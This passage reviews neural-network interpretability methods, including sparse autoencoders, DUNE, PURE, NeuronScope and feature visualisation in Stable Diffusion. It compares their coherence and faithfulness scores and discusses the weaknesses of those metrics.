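Suppose a layer has two neurons, and photographs of cats produce the activations (5, 0), cars (3, 4) and boats (0, 5). The first neuron responds to cats and cars, and the second to cars and boats. An SAE with directions only for cats and boats could describe a car as 3 × cat + 4 × boat, with a total activation of 7. Adding a direction for cars, (0.6, 0.8), lowers the total to 5, so training favours giving cars their own feature. PCA could not add this third direction, because its directions must be at right angles and two dimensions allow only two.

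The penalty also shrinks feature values. With λ = 1, the error and the penalty together are smallest when the car feature is 4.5 instead of 5, so the SAE rebuilds (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). The penalty can also favour the wrong features. If a photograph of a cat on a boat produces (5, 5), describing it as 5 × cat + 5 × boat gives a penalty of 10, while 6.25 × car + 1.25 × cat gives the same activations with a penalty of only 7.5. Training would then favour reporting a car that isn't there. Such errors matter little if cats and boats rarely appear together, which is also when superposition works well.

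### Scores for coherence and faithfulness

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the last layer of a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They used three measures of how monosemantic the units are:

- **Comparisons won:** three models that process both images and text look at the top nine images for two units from different methods and choose the more coherent set. The majority decides.
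- **C-Score:** this is the average similarity of a unit's top 100 images, according to the activations of the network under study. Images that activate the unit more strongly count for more.
- **SIM@1:** an image-and-text model chooses the single concept that best describes the unit. A larger model then estimates how strongly that concept is present in new images, and the score is the correlation between the activations predicted from these estimates and the real ones.

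They measured faithfulness by rebuilding the layer's activations from the new units. R² is the share of variance the reconstruction recovers, and accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs the network classifies correctly from the reconstruction. All values in the table are percentages.

| Method | Comparisons won | C-Score | SIM@1 | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 39.8 | 36.4 | 11.3 | 100 | 85.1 |
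| PCA | 42.3 | 35.6 | 12.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 46.6 | 41.9 | 14.6 | 66.9 | 84.9 |
| Basic SAE | 49.2 | 54.6 | 34.6 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 58.6 | 56.9 | 32.8 | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| Archetypal SAE | 62.8 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| DUNE | 79.1 | 71.1 | 42.9 | 100 | 85.1 |

Semi-NMF is a form of NMF that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the amounts. PCA keeps one direction for every four neurons in the layer, while the other new methods use about eight units per neuron.

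DUNE comes first on two of the three coherence measures and a close second on the other, where the Archetypal SAE's score varied a lot between runs. The larger number of units does not explain DUNE's scores. In DINOv2, dividing each neuron's weights at random gave a C-Score of 36% and a SIM@1 of 13%, compared with 65% and 34% for DUNE.

The advantage is less consistent in other networks. In DINOv2, Semi-NMF won 78% of its comparisons and DUNE only 67%. In ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, DUNE's SIM@1 was 18.5%, hardly better than the original neurons' 18.2% and far below the best SAE's 33%.

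In the table, PCA scored about the same as the original neurons. Keeping more components made the units less coherent. In DINOv2, the C-Score fell from 33% with a quarter of the components to 23% with all of them, compared with 36% for the neurons. The later components, which have less variance, therefore seem less coherent than the earlier ones.

Bağcı and colleagues did not score PURE, because they compared only methods that produce units with their own activations. They list it as lossless because it leaves the network unchanged. The nearest available comparison is a version of DUNE that uses PURE's clustering algorithm, k-means. In DINOv2, this version had a lower C-Score than DUNE with HDBSCAN (53% compared with 65%) but a slightly higher SIM@1 (36% compared with 34%).

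The SAEs in the table lost between 8% and 20% of the variance but hardly any accuracy. In DINOv2, accuracy fell more, from 84.3% to between 81% and 83% with most SAEs and to 78% with the basic one. JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly in both networks, but their features were less coherent than the original neurons.

Classification accuracy can also fail to reflect damage caused by reconstruction. Bağcı and colleagues replaced the activations in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words, with the Archetypal SAE's reconstruction. The new captions kept only about 80% of the other objects named in the original captions. With DUNE they kept 97%, the same as with the unaltered network. The Archetypal SAE's losses appeared before anyone had changed a feature, so an analyst who then switched one off could easily mistake some of this damage for the feature's effect.

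### Raw channels and SAE features in Stable Diffusion

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tested whether separating concepts makes visualisations more readable. They visualised the raw channels of one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then the same layer's SAE features. The diffusion model here is the network under study, not the image prior.

A diffusion model uses the same layer at every step, and a feature may be active at different steps for different reasons. For each feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore chose up to three steps at which it was most often among the strongest 20. They made a starting image by strengthening the feature while the model generated a picture. An optimiser then raised the feature's activation at the chosen step by changing the compressed form of the image that Stable Diffusion works on.

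The pictures for most raw channels showed no recognisable object. Channel 25 produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, fur and feathers. Channel 1214 produced shapes like butterflies at one step and noise at the other two. The pictures for SAE features were often much clearer, showing roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three steps, but at the third its pictures were plain and resembled the starting image.

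The most interesting case is feature 9984, whose optimised images showed delicate strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples had no object or texture in common, but they shared this diagonal composition, which is easy to overlook in the examples alone. This seems to be one of the rare cases in which an optimised image suggests something that the dataset examples do not. A good test would be to rotate some of the examples so that the diagonal runs the other way and check whether the activation falls.

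The starting images complicate the comparison. Without them, both raw channels and SAE features gave only noise, so a clear picture of a rose might come largely from the rose that the model had already generated. This doesn't explain the diagonal or the human figure, because strengthening those two features had produced mostly uniform images with no clear sign of either.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the poor pictures for raw channels to polysemanticity. Channel 25 is weak evidence for this, because all its dataset examples were animals, mostly dogs, cats and bears. It may respond to a single concept, "animal", with many facets that the optimiser blended. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also note that the optimiser pushed both raw channels far above their normal activations, to 14.3 for channel 25 instead of the usual 3 to 5. But high activations alone don't explain the difference, because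 the optimiser also pushed the diagonal feature to 10.6, about three times its highest value in normal use, and that picture was still readable.

The two sets of pictures also used different regularisers, because each worked best with its own. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned these settings on small sets of channels and features and judged the results by eye. The picture of one SAE feature first looked like a muddy crowd, and showed cables only after they strengthened the regularisation. The comparison therefore shows that an SAE can make some features readable, but not how many. Szokalski and Modrzejewski add that an SAE feature may itself have several facets, which the optimiser could also blend.

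### Modes of language-model neurons

Neurons in language models have the same problem, though they are usually described in sentences instead of pictures. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's description into several "modes".

1. Collect the passages of text that activate the neuron most, and ask a language model, GPT-4o, to describe what they have in common.
2. Ask it to break these descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates when the # symbol appears in a comment".
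3. Convert each condition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cluster these lists with HDBSCAN.
4. Take the most central condition in each cluster, and have GPT-4o rewrite it up to five times to predict the neuron's activations better.

A separate model predicts the activations from each description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found about five modes per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting improved the average score in every layer. These averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 before rewriting and from 0.39 to 0.66 after.

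This is good evidence that feedback from the activations improves a description. It doesn't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one, because the version without rewriting had the same number of modes.

The method also clusters GPT-4o's descriptions of the neuron rather than the inputs that activated it. For one neuron in Llama, the three modes were the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea, not three facets. The higher count for Llama could therefore partly reflect more varied wording in the descriptions.

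Bağcı and colleagues also tried DUNE on language models, where it produced far more subunits. In one layer of the small model Gemma 3 270M, it made about 26 per neuron, again with settings chosen to match the size of the SAEs. One neuron's 24 subunits included some for font styles, dates in error logs and the Middle East. Descriptions of DUNE's subunits scored 76% at predicting activity on new text, compared with 62% for descriptions of the original neurons and 81% for the best SAE. In another test, a language model had to pick out the passage that did not belong with four others. DUNE scored 20.8% and the original neurons 20.3%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

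### Similarity according to another model

Most of these scores use a model to measure how similar images or passages are, and that measure may not match what the unit detects. One ResNet-50 unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so a method that grouped images by what the unit detects would keep them together and score worse. Dreyer and colleagues, who report this case, ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the network treats differently. CLIP would probably make the same mistake with a unit like the "something underwater" one, which may detect a rounded outline.

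The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Bağcı and colleagues clustered DINOv2's activations directly and used the cluster centres as new directions, much as O'Mahony and co-workers had done. This gave a C-Score of 80%, compared with 65% for DUNE. But the C-Score measures similarity in the same activation space used for clustering, which gave the method an unfair advantage. On SIM@1, it scored 26% and DUNE scored 34%.

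Coherence scores also tend to rise when a unit is split too finely. Red peppers resemble one another more than they resemble green ones, so dividing a "bell pepper" unit by colour would raise its C-Score even though the unit was already monosemantic. Dreyer and colleagues found that images within a cluster generally became more similar as they increased the number of clusters.

Changing the subunits and observing the effect on the network avoids most of these problems. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision for 2,955 pairs of an image and an object named in its caption. They found the subunits that supported the object, set some or all of them to zero, and had a language model check whether the new caption still mentioned the object. With one setting, DUNE removed the object from 36% of the captions and kept 75% of the other objects. Setting the original neurons to zero removed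 the object from at most 19% of the captions and kept 78% of the others. In one case, "pizza" became "flatbread" in the new caption, which still described the toppings and the wooden board.

They also tried changing the features by other amounts, and scored each amount by multiplying the share of target objects removed by the share of other objects kept. The best score was 39% for DUNE, 32% for an SAE and 23% for the original neurons. DUNE's best setting removed 69% of the target objects but also 44% of the others, so its subunits are still far from isolating one concept each.

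### Facets outside the top images

A method that clusters a unit's top images can find only the facets that appear among them. PURE uses only 100 images per unit, so it would probably miss the dogs in Oikarinen and Weng's unit for snow and skiing, and the medium activations of CLIP's Africa unit.

DUNE goes much further down the ranking of activations. For the DINOv2 network, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two positions from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in all, so the top 400,000 are roughly 15% of the sample. A facet that activates the unit only weakly could still fall below this cutoff, and a rare one might have fewer than the 1,000 examples that HDBSCAN needs to form a cluster. An SAE learns from weak activations as well as strong ones, though a rare concept adds little to its reconstruction error and may not get its own direction. Like multifaceted feature visualisation,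 all of these methods miss a facet that isn't in the data. Liu and colleagues similarly note that NeuronScope's modes may depend on the quality and variety of the text samples.

If DUNE misses a facet, that facet ends up in the subunits for other facets. Suppose the unit for cats and cars has a fourth input, for violin strings, with a weight of 1, and that violins activate the unit too weakly to be among the top inputs. Strings contribute nothing to either cluster, so the cat and car subunits share this weight equally. For a violin that activates the strings input at 5, the original unit's output is 5 − 2 = 3, and each subunit's is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The subunits' outputs still add up to the original output, but the violin now weakly activates both the cat subunit and the car subunit.

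An analyst could look for such cases among photographs that activate several subunits about equally. Some would show a cat sitting on a car, and others might show a facet that the clustering missed.
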